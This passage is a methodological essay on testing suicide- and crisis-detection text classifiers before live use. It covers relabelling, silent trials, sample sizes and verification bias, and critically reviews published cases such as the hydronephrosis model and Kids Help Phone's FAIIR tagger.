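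A helpline can measure the effect of speech recognition errors by having staff correct the transcripts of a random sample of calls, then running the same model on both versions. The people and the labels stay the same, so any difference in recall comes from the errors. If recall is still low on the corrected transcripts, better speech recognition will not solve the problem, and the helpline has to look at spoken wording, the case mix or the labels.

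SMS and web chat are similar, but long messages may be split over SMS and usually stay whole in web chat. A single standard SMS holds 160 characters, so phones may split anything longer, and a system that scores each part alone can separate "I want to" from the words that follow. Badawi and colleagues describe Kids Help Phone as offering support by calls, SMS and browser-based text. A service like this could evaluate the same tagger separately on each text channel.

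The difference between the two scores would still reflect who the users are as well as which medium they use. People who text may be younger than those who use a browser, or may contact the service from school. To isolate the effect of format, the service could take stored web chats, split them where SMS would have split them, and score both versions. Because the people and words are the same in both versions, any difference in score would come from the format.

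### From human counsellors to chatbots

A classifier trained on crisis-line conversations may lose the clues in counsellors' questions when it is used on chatbot conversations, because a chatbot may not ask about suicide at all. People also use chatbots for many other reasons, which lowers the event rate, and they may return to the same subject over several weeks.

People may also write differently to a machine. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that messages to human agents were 14.5% more polite and formal and 5.3% more grammatically fluent than messages to assistants based on large language models. A classifier trained on conversations between people could therefore have to handle shorter and blunter text. But *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) found that people adjusted their wording towards the other speaker's at about the same rate whether that speaker was a person or a language model.

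The two findings are compatible, because people can be blunter overall and still adjust to their partner as much as before. The second study also found that language models copy their users' wording more than people do. If a classifier reads both sides of a conversation, a chatbot that repeats a user's bleak phrases could make the conversation appear more severe than a counsellor's calmer replies would. Neither study measured how people disclose suicidal thoughts, so the effect on recall is unknown.

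Developers have published little that would show how much accuracy a classifier loses when it moves from conversations with human counsellors to conversations with a chatbot. Zuromski and colleagues describe research on real-time suicide risk detection in deployed consumer chatbots as virtually nonexistent. Their review excludes products built for mental health, such as Ash. The audit of Ash covers real conversations but can't be used to measure the loss, because it doesn't compare the classifier's accuracy there with its accuracy anywhere else.

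Chatbots can also act as classifiers. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested them on 112 fictional cases. For each case, a chatbot received all the relevant facts in one message and had to choose one of four levels of urgency. The chatbots underrated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), but 97% of all their errors were ratings that were too urgent. They reported high confidence in all 23 underratings, so a service could not have used their confidence to find the missed emergencies.

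The messages had a median length of 564 words. Very few people open a conversation with a message that long, and a chatbot that recognises an emergency from a full account may fail to ask the questions needed to get that account from a user. Weilnhammer and colleagues recommend testing this next.

### Separating transfer failure from different labels

The same study shows how much a score can depend on the labels alone. The 5.5% miss rate is based on the urgency levels the researchers specified when they created the cases. Fifty clinicians also rated the cases independently. Among cases that at least 75% of them considered emergencies, the same chatbot answers underrated 35 of 430, or 8.1%. The miss rate rose by almost half because the clinicians' labels defined a partly different group of emergencies. Two clinicians rating the same case chose the same level only 63% of the time.

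What labellers are asked to judge also affects a classifier's measured performance. In *DistressBench*, clinicians reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 when they judged a chatbot's final reply, but only about 0.03 when they labelled the same conversations turn by turn. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model would score very poorly against the turn-by-turn labels, however well it classified the text.

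To separate the two causes, services can relabel a shared sample. Suppose that service A built a classifier and service B wants to use it. B draws a random sample of its conversations, and staff from each service label all of them under their own rules, without seeing the model's output. Let R(text, rules) be the model's recall on one service's text under one service's rules. Then:

total gap = R(A, A) − R(B, B)

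transfer failure = R(A, A) − R(B, A)

label difference = R(B, A) − R(B, B)

The last two add up to the total gap, as time and pipeline did in the hospital study. In this invented example, A counts only active suicidal thoughts as a crisis, while B also counts a passive wish to be dead.

| Text from | Rules from | Crises | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service A | Service A | 200 | 160 | 0.80 |
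| Service B | Service A | 70 | 54 | 0.77 |
| Service B | Service B | 100 | 60 | 0.60 |

Of the total gap of 0.20, transfer failure accounts for 0.03 and the label difference for 0.17. The model finds most of the conversations that count as crises under A's rules, but flags only 6 of the 30 that count as crises under B's rules alone. More text labelled under A's rules would not help B much, so B needs to either train the model on text labelled under its own rules or accept A's definition.

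If the model had instead flagged only 42 of the 70 crises under A's rules, recall would be 0.60 under both sets of rules. The whole gap would then be transfer failure, and B would have to look for the cause in its users' wording, the length of its conversations or its data feed.

The test requires a lot of labelling. If 5% of conversations are crises under B's rules, finding 100 of them means labelling about 2,000 conversations twice. Even then, the 95% confidence interval for the recall of 0.77 runs from about 0.66 to 0.85, so the test could still miss some transfer failure. Each service should also have two people label part of the sample independently. If colleagues at the same service disagree as often as staff from different services do, the rules may be the same, with the disagreement coming from cases that are hard to judge.

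Relabelling works only when a reader can decide the label from the text. A reader can't work out a person's score on a depression questionnaire from their Facebook posts, so researchers have to give both groups the same questionnaire, as Rai and colleagues did, and check separately that it measures depression equally well in each group.

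## How a silent test is run

Relabelling stored conversations can show whether a model suits a service's users and labelling rules, but not how well it performs on the live feed. To test that, the service has to run the model on incoming conversations without using its output. The score can still be misleading if staff see the output or if nobody reads the messages the model left unflagged.

### The procedure

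A crisis line could run a silent test in six steps:

1. Fix the model, the threshold and every program that prepares the text, such as a keyword filter. If another company hosts the model, fix its version too.
2. Write down how many cases the test needs, which labelling rules apply and which results would justify live use.
3. Connect the model to the live feed, and save each score with the time and the exact text that the model read.
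4. Keep the scores off staff screens, out of the client's record and out of the queue order.
5. Have people who cannot see the scores label the conversations under the rules from step 2.
6. Compare the results with the archive score, then apply the criteria.

If the developers correct a fault partway through the silent test, the cases that revealed it become development data, and the corrected model must be tested on new cases. The archive and live scores must measure performance on the same task, with the same labelling rules and the same part of the conversation. If the scores still differ, extracting the silent test's cases again from the archive and scoring the model on them separates the effect of time from the effect of the pipeline.

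Criteria are most useful when the result is unclear. Suppose a line will go live only if the whole 95% confidence interval for recall lies above 0.75. If the model flags 170 of 200 crises, the interval runs from 0.79 to 0.89 and the model passes. If it flags 42 of 50, recall is almost the same, but the interval runs from 0.72 to 0.92 and the line has to extend the test. Without a written rule, a manager keen to launch could call 0.84 good enough. The line also needs a limit on false alarms per shift.

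*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, published in July 2026, adds subgroup checks and stress tests on difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants. For the stress tests, a crisis line might use conversations that switch between languages.

### Why staff should not see the output

Visible flags can change the labels that the test depends on. In the earlier example of 1,000 messages, the classifier caught 40 of 50 crises and raised 95 false alarms. If responders saw the flags while labelling, they might accept 20 of the false alarms as crises and overlook 4 of the 10 crises that had no flag. By their labels, the classifier would have caught 60 of 66 crises. Recall would rise from 0.80 to 0.91 and precision from 0.30 to 0.44, although the classifier's output would be the same.

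A flag can also change the conversation. A counsellor who sees one may ask about suicide sooner, and the answer may supply the evidence for the label, making the classifier look more accurate than it is. If the label is a later event, such as a suicide attempt, flags can make the classifier look less accurate than it is. When a flag leads to help that prevents an attempt, the flag counts as a false alarm.

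Hiding the model's output from staff is harder to justify when it flags someone at immediate risk whom they have overlooked. A helpline could have a separate clinician read the flags and step in where necessary. It would then need to label those conversations using only the text from before the clinician stepped in, because the model influenced what came after.

### Real-time runs and later batches

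It is easier to wait a few months, extract the new conversations from the archive and run the fixed model over all of them at once. Staff have no scores to see during those months, so the scores cannot influence the labels. But the test leaves out the live pipeline, because the model reads archived text.

Saving the text exactly as it arrived removes most of that problem. But scoring it later in a batch doesn't show whether a score would have been ready while the person was waiting, or how often the system would have failed to run, as it sometimes did in the Michigan hospital study.

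*Project CANAIRI*, a page by the Australian Institute for Machine Learning, defines silent mode as running a tool on "live or near-live data" and making inferences in real time. "Near-live" could cover a delay of a minute or a day. That difference is decisive for triage, so anyone who publishes a silent test should state when the model processed each case and which system the case came from.

### A collapse and its repair

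The best-documented case of a silent test that exposed a failing model comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images, not text, to predict which kidneys would need surgery in infants with hydronephrosis. Hydronephrosis is a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage, and it often goes away by itself.

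From August to December 2020, a research team recorded the model's predictions while the clinical team, who could not see the predictions, treated patients as usual. The label was whether the child had surgery. If the surgeons had seen the predictions, a high score might have led them to operate, and the operation would then have counted as proof that the score was right.

The developers had chosen a threshold with a target recall of 0.90. The table covers the version of the model that eventually included the child's age and the side of the kidney.

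| Training data | Test data | Change | AUC | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Random 20% of archive | None | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Archive | First silent test | None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Archive | First silent test | Age and side added | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Archive | First silent test | Image format also corrected | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Archive and first silent test | Second silent test | Retrained | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

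In the first silent test, the model flagged all 523 kidney scans, so recall alone would have made it look perfect. The published confidence interval for the AUC runs from 0.50 to 0.50, which suggests that the model gave nearly every scan the same score. Random scores would have produced an interval extending several points on either side.

Kwong and colleagues suspected three causes for the drop in AUC. The new patients were younger, averaging 35 weeks old instead of 61. Right kidneys made up 42% of those that needed surgery, compared with 36% in the archive. The archived images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC by only 0.01. Cropping and normalising the new images in the same way as the old ones did not help either. The team then saved the processed images as JPEGs and read them back in, and the AUC rose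 to 0.85. With the same correction but without age and side, it was 0.84, so the file format accounts for nearly all of the drop.

*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that reviewing differences between the populations before the silent test could have saved time and resources. But those differences explained very little here. An easier check would have been to send a few archived images through the live system and see whether they got the same scores as before. A crisis line can do the same with 20 archived conversations in an afternoon.

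The team found the correction by experimenting on the same scans that gave the 0.85, so that figure is not an independent result. The second silent test is better evidence. It used 711 new scans from 202 patients and gave an AUC of 0.91, or 0.92 without age and side. The model had also been retrained by then, so the further rise may come from the extra training data, easier cases or both. The researchers treated repeated scans of the same child as independent, which probably makes their confidence intervals too narrow.

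The repair was also less complete when judged at the chosen threshold than when judged by AUC. Specificity was 0.54, so the model still flagged 46% of the kidneys that did not need surgery. With 75 scans of kidneys that needed surgery and 636 of kidneys that did not, precision was about 0.20. Kwong and colleagues say that specificity was above 50% in every subgroup and conclude that all of them would benefit, but their results include a specificity of 48% for swelling on the left side. They do not report setting a minimum specificity before the test.

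The researchers also used the test period to check whether the tool was practical and whether families supported its use. A prediction took less than a minute, and 68% of the 44 families who answered a questionnaire supported the use of AI in their care. Some of the others feared that AI would replace contact with the doctor.

### Published trials and guidance

Most silent trials are documented less fully. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Tikhomirov et al., 2026) screened 891 articles from 2015 to 2025 and included 75. The great majority of the 75 reported technical measures such as AUC, precision and recall. Far fewer reported checking the model's output against what clinicians in that setting had established about the patient, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. Researchers also gave relatively little attention to how people would work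 with the tool or to consulting those it would affect.

A recall figure is only as reliable as the search for missed cases, so the lack of checking is the more serious finding for anyone relying on these scores. The published trials may also overrepresent models that performed well. Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the review, calls the silent trial "the algorithm graveyard" on the AIML page, and hospitals have little reason to write up a model they have dropped.

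Terminology varied as much as method. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for a silent trial. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review from July 2026, uses "bridge-phase or silent evaluations". A search for only one of these terms will miss studies, and the count of 75 may well be too low.

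In February 2026, Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) stated that no formal guidelines for silent trials existed. The Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials (CANAIRI) aims to write them. McCradden leads the project, which grew out of her work at the Toronto hospital and includes the scoping review. AIML's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025) reported that the project had a 30-person steering group and planned to follow the review with interviews, a survey of experts and practical resources for health services.

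The project prefers the term "translational trial" because it thinks these tests should cover legal, economic and human factors as well as accuracy. The wider scope makes sense for a crisis line, where a model with good recall could still fail because nobody has time to read its alerts. Staff can count the alerts per shift during the same silent run. McCradden and her colleagues also point out that a service can use the trial to choose its threshold. If it does, the service needs further cases to measure accuracy at that threshold, for the same reason that the Toronto team needed a second test.

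### How many cases the test needs

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, give formulas for the size of such a test. For an expected recall R, an event rate π and a 95% confidence interval of R ± d, they amount to:

true crises needed = R × (1 − R) × (1.96 / d)²

messages needed = true crises needed / π

Estimating a recall of 0.85 to within 3 percentage points takes about 544 true crises (0.85 × 0.15 × (1.96 / 0.03)²). At CMD-1's event rate of 0.55%, a service would need about 99,000 messages to find that many.

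| Margin on a recall of 0.85 | True crises | Messages at 0.55% | Messages at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.03 | 544 | 99,000 | 10,900 |
| ±0.05 | 196 | 35,600 | 3,900 |
| ±0.10 | 49 | 8,900 | 980 |

Whittle and colleagues suggest a margin of 5 points or less. A company with 3,300 messages a day could reach the 3-point margin in a month. A crisis line with 200 conversations a day and an event rate of 5% would need nearly eight weeks, and much longer to get the same margin for each group of users.

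*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) describes a common mistake made when lawyers use software to find relevant documents. Vendors claim a margin of error of 2 points for a random sample of 2,400 documents. That margin applies to shares of the whole sample, but vendors imply that it also applies to recall. At an event rate of 0.55%, a sample of 2,400 messages would contain about 13 crises. If the model flagged 11 of them, the interval for recall would run from about 0.55 to 0.98.

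The formula is unreliable for small samples and for scores close to 0 or 1, as Whittle and colleagues warn. In the second hydronephrosis test, for example, the published recall for girls is 100%, with a confidence interval from 100% to 100%, but only six of the scans from girls showed kidneys that needed surgery. An exact interval would run from 54% to 100%.

To calculate the sample size, a service also has to guess the recall, which is what the test is meant to measure. If recall turns out to be 0.70 instead of 0.85, 544 crises give a margin of nearly 4 points. Riley (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, proposes starting from a range of plausible values and choosing a sample that will probably be large enough across that range. Another option is to ask how much further data would improve the decision about using the model,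 since a crisis line can reject a model that misses half of all crises without a 3-point margin. In an example with COVID-19 patients, this approach required considerably fewer cases than estimating calibration precisely.

### Crises among the unflagged messages

Measuring precision takes far less reading than measuring recall. About 960 flagged messages are enough to estimate a precision of 0.66 to within 3 percentage points. To measure recall, the service has to find the crises that the model missed, and reading 99,000 messages at 30 seconds each would take 825 hours. Services may therefore be tempted to label little besides the flagged messages. This causes verification bias, an error that arises when the model's output influences which cases people check.

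Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, illustrate verification bias with an invented cancer screening programme. Of 500 people, 100 have an abnormal scan. Doctors biopsy 75 of these and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 people with normal scans and find 5. Among everyone who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the people with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones. If, within each group, cancer is as common in the people who were not biopsied as in those who were, there are about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, and recall is 67/117, or 57%.

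This way of scaling up is the standard correction, which Begg and Greenes devised. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that it uses the proportions among people who were checked to estimate the cases among those who were not. It works only if, within each group, the choice of whom to check is unrelated to who has the disease. Using staff reports to choose which messages to check would break that condition, because people report the messages that look worst.

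CMD-1's live test relied on such reports, so Swaminathan and colleagues had a weaker check for negatives than for positives. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, this makes both recall and specificity look too high.

The remedy is to audit a random sample of the unflagged messages. In medicine, this can mean unnecessary biopsies for healthy people. For text, the costs are reading time and some loss of privacy. If the model flagged C crises and left U messages unflagged, and readers find k crises in a random n of those, then:

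estimated missed crises = U × k / n

estimated recall = C / (C + U × k / n)

Suppose a model catches 516 crises in a month and leaves about 101,700 messages unflagged, and clinicians read 2,000 of the unflagged messages. If they find one crisis, the estimated number of missed crises is 101,700 / 2,000, or about 51, and estimated recall is 516/567, or 0.91. The next table shows how much these estimates depend on that one message.

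| Crises found in 2,000 audited | Estimated missed crises | Estimated recall | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.73 to 1.00 |
| 1 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.65 to 1.00 |
| 2 | 102 | 0.84 | 0.58 to 0.98 |
| 3 | 153 | 0.77 | 0.54 to 0.94 |

If the audit finds one crisis, the true number of missed crises could be anywhere from 1 to about 283. Even if it finds none, recall could still be as low as 0.73. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) makes the same point about document searches, where a small sample may contain no relevant documents and give a misleading impression of perfect recall.

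Recall can remain uncertain even after clinicians read the unflagged messages with the highest scores. Suppose they read the top 5,700 and find 40 crises, then find none in a random 2,000 of the other 96,000. Estimated recall is 516/556, or 0.93, but up to 177 crises could remain among the 96,000, which would lower recall to 0.70.

Narrowing the interval to about 5 points either way in one month would take an audit of roughly 17,000 messages. A service can spread the work by auditing 2,000 messages a month for a year. If every month resembles the first, the model catches 6,192 crises and the auditors find 12 that it missed among 24,000 messages. Estimated recall is still 0.91, but the interval narrows to between 0.85 and 0.95. This estimate is an average over the year, so a drop in recall in the last two months could easily go unnoticed.

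The readers also have to stay alert through thousands of harmless messages, and they may skim if they know that the model flagged none of the messages they are reading. The service can mix in flagged messages without marking them, so that the readers can't tell which ones the model flagged. The service can then also measure how often the readers miss a crisis that other clinicians have confirmed.

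## What silent tests of health text classifiers found

Responders at Kids Help Phone tag every conversation, so the silent test of the line's FAIIR tool had labels for all 84,832 conversations, and nobody had to search for missed cases. Obadinma and colleagues report almost no loss of accuracy. The averages support that, but accuracy fell much more for several individual tags.

### FAIIR's design

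FAIIR's archive of 703,975 SMS conversations covers January 2018 to February 2023. The developers used 60% for training, 20% for choosing settings, and 20% (140,795) for the archive test. All three parts cover the same five years, so the test has the weaknesses of a random split.

FAIIR is built on Longformer, a language model for long documents. A standard model compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. Longformer compares most tokens only with nearby ones, which lets FAIIR process 2,000 tokens, enough to cover 94.4% of conversations in full. In a trial on 50,000 conversations, Longformer and a BERT model pretrained on dialogue both had an F1 of 0.56, and the developers chose Longformer because it accepts longer input.

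FAIIR combines the scores of three Longformers, all pretrained on the line's conversations, with slightly different starting points and settings. The most common tag, anxiety or stress, applies to more than 244,000 conversations, and the rarest, prank, applies to about 2,800. Because of this imbalance, the developers trained two of the three models on extra copies of conversations with rare tags. FAIIR also takes as input each conversation's priority level, which an algorithm assigns using the texter's first words.

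The developers tried thresholds from 0.25 to 0.5 and chose 0.25 because they preferred a few irrelevant tags to a missed one. In the archive test, this gave a recall of 0.81 and a precision of 0.58, compared with 0.64 and 0.65 at 0.5.

### The overall result

The silent test covered conversations from February to September 2023. The researchers calculated precision, recall and F1 for each conversation over all its tags, then averaged these scores across conversations.

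| Threshold 0.25 | Archive test | Silent test | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.58 | 0.57 | −1 | −1.7% |
| Recall | 0.81 | 0.79 | −2 | −2.5% |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.62 | −2 | −3.1% |
| Every tag correct | 0.25 | 0.27 | +2 | +8% |

Obadinma and colleagues report "less than a 2% drop" in precision, recall and F1. That can be true only if the drop is measured in percentage points and the unrounded losses in recall and F1 were just under two points. F1 fell by about 3% relative to its starting value. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because the margin of error on an average over 84,832 conversations is about 0.2 points.

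The share of conversations with every tag correct rose while F1 fell. This could happen if the new period contained more conversations with a single easy tag. The researchers mention that "Did Not Engage", the tag for people who never answer the greeting, was more common in the silent test.

Averaging over conversations also gives common tags most of the weight. If each of the 19 tags counts equally, mean F1 falls by nearly four points, from 0.58 to 0.55. Precision falls by about four points and recall by about one.

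### The scores by tag

The February 2025 preprint appears to have two rows of silent-test scores in the wrong order. For all 19 tags, recall is lower in the row labelled with a threshold of 0.25 than in the row labelled 0.5. With a fixed model, this is impossible because the lower threshold flags everything the higher one does. The overall averages also fit only if the labels are swapped. The journal may have corrected this before publication. The table below uses the corrected order.

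| Tag | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide | 0.63 → 0.59 | 0.87 → 0.87 | 0.73 → 0.70 | 0.95 → 0.94 |
| Self-harm | 0.55 → 0.55 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Sexual abuse | 0.47 → 0.41 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 0.62 → 0.57 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
| Substance abuse | 0.32 → 0.34 | 0.86 → 0.87 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
| Third party in crisis | 0.64 → 0.52 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.76 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.99 |
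| Gender or sexual identity | 0.52 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.89 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.99 → 0.98 |
| Prank | 0.34 → 0.26 | 0.66 → 0.57 | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.96 → 0.97 |
| Testing the system | 0.41 → 0.27 | 0.73 → 0.62 | 0.53 → 0.38 | 0.97 → 0.95 |

For suicide, recall stayed at 0.87 while precision fell from 0.63 to 0.59, possibly because the tag applied less often. The odds that a flag was correct fell by about 15%, from 1.70 (0.63/0.37) to 1.44 (0.59/0.41). If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, the odds that a conversation concerned suicide must also have fallen by about 15%, as they would if the share of such conversations fell from 20% to about 17%. Alternatively, the tag may have been as common as before while the false-positive rate rose by about 18%. Comparing the tag's share in the two periods would show which explanation is right. Obadinma and colleagues say only that the mix of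 tags stayed largely consistent, which does not rule out a change this small.

The Testing tag, which marks people checking whether the number is real, lost 15 points of F1, while its AUC fell by only 0.02. When a tag is rare, its precision can change a lot with little effect on AUC. If the tag applied to 500 of every 100,000 conversations in both periods, the tool would find 365 of them in the archive and raise 525 false alarms. In the silent test, it would find 310 and raise 838 false alarms. The 313 extra false alarms are only 0.3% of the 99,500 conversations the tag doesn't apply to, so they can lower AUC by at most 0.003.

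If the testing tag was rarer in live conversations, that could explain its lower precision but not the 11-point fall in recall. If about 0.5% of conversations had the tag, chance would rarely produce a fall of more than six points. Either people were testing the line in new ways, or responders were using the tag differently.

The headings for "Depressed" and "Did Not Engage" may also be swapped. The table gives depression an AUC of 0.96 and non-engagement 0.85, although an unanswered greeting should be much easier to recognise than a low mood. The developers later raised the threshold for depression to 0.4 and lowered it for non-engagement to 0.2, which should have reduced recall for depression and increased it for non-engagement. Instead, recall rose from 0.86 to 0.87 for depression and fell from 0.78 to 0.60 for non-engagement.

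If the headings are reversed, F1 for depression was 0.62 in the archive and 0.56 in the silent test, not 0.75 and 0.77. This matters because Obadinma and colleagues list depression among the tool's strongest tags, and the 0.75 figure appears again in *Transforming Youth Mental Health Support* (2025), a summary by the Vector Institute, which helped develop FAIIR.

### What the FAIIR test covered

The silent test probably did not use the live feed, since Obadinma and colleagues describe the new conversations as an additional batch. If so, its score does not reflect pipeline differences such as the effect of the line's scrubbing program, which sometimes removed whole sentences and harmless words like "turkey".

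Some of the 57,031 people in the silent test had also contacted the line during the training period. The researchers expected this overlap but could not measure it because their data were unlinked. A returning texter may describe the same situation in similar words, which makes the conversation easier to tag. Kids Help Phone will also have returning texters in live use, so the overlap does not invalidate the result for that service, but it weakens the result as evidence for a line with different users.

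Only one responder labelled each conversation, usually without a second review. If a texter mentions bullying and self-harm but the responder tags only self-harm, a correct bullying tag from FAIIR counts as a false alarm. Some of the low precision therefore comes from incomplete labels, which also make changes in precision hard to interpret. If responders tagged fewer issues in 2023, precision would have fallen even if the texts had not changed.

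To check the labels, the developers asked 12 responders to review 40 conversations from the archive test. Six people read each conversation, three with FAIIR's tags and three without. Measured against the reviewers' judgement, FAIIR had an average F1 of 0.64 and a recall of 0.82, compared with 0.47 and 0.56 for the original tags.

These conversations were a poor sample for judging the original tags. Half were drawn at random from conversations with at least four original tags. The developers chose some of the others because the original tags looked wrong or incomplete, so those tags were likely to do badly. It is also unclear which reviewers supplied the comparison. According to the article's text, it came from reviewers who worked without FAIIR's tags, but according to the caption to the results, it came from those who saw them. Reviewers who had seen the tags might have accepted some they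 would not have chosen themselves.

The widely repeated figure of 90.9% agreement between responders and FAIIR also comes from the review of the 40 selected conversations, although Vector Institute attributes it to the silent test. In the silent test, precision was 0.57 and recall was 0.79.

Based on the review, the developers then raised the thresholds for five common tags to 0.3 or 0.4 and lowered the rest to 0.2. Measured against the reviewers' tags, precision rose from 0.62 to 0.66 and recall fell from 0.82 to 0.76. In the silent test, the new thresholds raised precision by one point but lowered recall by four and F1 by one, to 0.61. Either 40 conversations were too few to set 19 thresholds, or the reviewers applied the tags differently from the responders on shift.

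### How the mix of cases changes an average

An average score can fall even when the model performs exactly as well as before on every kind of case. Suppose that a model finds 90% of crises stated openly and 50% of those expressed only through hints. If h is the share of hard cases, then:

overall recall = (1 − h) × 0.9 + h × 0.5

Recall is 0.82 when 20% of cases are hard and 0.78 when 30% are. A silent test would show a four-point loss, twice FAIIR's overall loss in recall, even though the model was no worse at hard cases or at the others.

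A change in the mix of cases can also hide a real decline. Suppose hard cases fall from 30% to 20% of crises, while recall falls from 0.90 to 0.87 on the easy ones and from 0.50 to 0.45 on the hard ones. Overall recall rises slightly, from 0.780 to 0.786. To remove this effect, a service can calculate recall for each kind of case in the new data, then average the results, weighted by each kind's share of the archive's crises. This gives 0.82 again in the first example and 0.74 in the second, down from 0.78.

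Obadinma and colleagues divided FAIIR's archive test set by priority level and found an average F1 of 0.64 for medium-priority conversations and 0.65 for high-priority ones. They concluded that priority made little difference, but it made a large difference for the suicide tag.

| Suicide tag, threshold 0.25 | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium priority | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
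| High priority | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

AUC was slightly lower for high-priority conversations, but F1 was 19 points higher. Suicide is much more common in these conversations, so a flag is more likely to be correct. About 13% of conversations were high priority, and the published recalls imply that these contained roughly a third of all suicide conversations. If the high-priority share fell to 9% and nothing else changed, overall precision for the suicide tag would fall by about two points, which is half of the drop from 0.63 to 0.59 in the silent test. This remains one possible explanation, because the researchers do not report silent-test scores by priority.

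### Immune side effects in hospital notes

A more recent silent test, on hospital notes instead of conversations, showed a much larger drop. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system that searches each note for six side effects of immune checkpoint inhibitors, including inflammation of the lungs, liver and heart. These cancer drugs can cause the immune system to attack healthy organs.

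The system divides the work among several "agents", which are separate calls to OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini. One detects a possible event. Others grade its severity, judge whether the doctor blamed the drug, and assess how certain the doctor was. The system repeats detection and grading three times, and another call settles any disagreement. In the archive test, this repetition raised F1 for detecting current events from 0.78 to 0.92.

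From May to July 2025, the system ran silently at a Boston health system. Each morning, it processed new notes about patients who had received one of the drugs in the past year. Across 884 notes, its F1 score was 0.76 overall, 0.72 for current events and 0.79 for past ones.

The archive figure of 0.92 and the silent-test figure of 0.76 can't be compared directly, because the first covers detection of current events, while the second combines severity, attribution to the drug and certainty, each reduced to a yes-or-no answer, for current and past events. The closest comparisons are for attribution and certainty separately. F1 for attribution was between 0.92 and 0.94 in the archive and 0.77 in the silent test. F1 for certainty was between 0.93 and 0.95 in the archive and 0.80 in the silent test. These comparisons also suggest a loss of about 15 points.

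Part of that loss may come from a difference in how F1 was calculated. Each archive F1 is the average of two scores, one for notes with an event and one for notes without. It is unclear from the description of the silent test whether its F1 also includes both. Suppose it covers only notes with an event. If the archive average was 0.92 and notes without an event scored 0.98, then notes with an event scored 0.86, and the loss on those notes would be about 10 points.

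Gallifant and colleagues attribute the decline to a wider range of patients, new record templates and differences in how clinicians write. The types of note had also changed. The researchers selected archive patients who had at least one progress or visit note, while the silent test also included radiology reports, emergency records and discharge summaries. The archive test had only 263 notes, from at most 100 hospital or clinic encounters, so it could easily have missed much of this variety.

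The system's instructions may also have suited the way doctors described pneumonitis, or inflammation of the lungs, in the archive better than the way they described it in 2025. The developers wrote and refined the instructions using 26 notes, all from patients with pneumonitis. In the archive test, the system's F1 of 0.96 for pneumonitis tied for the highest of the six conditions, but in the silent test its combined score of 0.71 was the lowest.

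The labels could also have made the silent score too high. A single research assistant labelled all the notes after the first 102. The planned measures included "override rates", which may mean that the assistant saw the system's answers and could change them. The same project tested how strongly such answers influence people in a randomised experiment with 17 research staff. Seeing the system's output raised the staff's agreement with each other, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on another. But the share of correct severity grades rose only from 0.80 to 0.84, a difference that could be due to chance.

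In the archive, a list of 779 search terms detected events about as well as some of the language models. Running the same list in the silent test would have helped to explain the drop. If the list had also lost 15 points, that would probably mean the new notes or their labels were harder for any method. If it had not declined, the problem would lie in the language model or its instructions.

### Other tests on new patients

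Tests of this kind remain rare, though Jiang and colleagues published one in 2023 for NYUTron, a language model trained on hospital notes. *From Triage to Discharge* (2026), a survey of text-processing research for emergency departments, found that only one of 46 papers collected data alongside live care. Another 24 used stored records, and 21 used simulated or synthetic data. None reported clinical deployment in an emergency department.

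The survey does not cover every relevant project. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes COMPOSER-LLM, which predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from clinical notes, laboratory results and vital signs. The system ran in two emergency departments in San Diego from May 2024 and sent alerts to nurses, so this was not a silent test.

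COMPOSER-LLM's recall fell from 72.1% in the archive to 70.8% in live use, while precision rose from 52.9% to 58.2%. False alarms stayed almost the same, at 0.0087 and 0.0086 per patient-hour. If precision and false alarms count alerts in the same way, the system raised more true alarms at nearly the same recall, which implies that sepsis was about 25% more common per patient-hour in the new period. The higher precision may therefore reflect more sepsis cases rather than a better model. The alerts could also have prompted staff to test for sepsis and record it more often.

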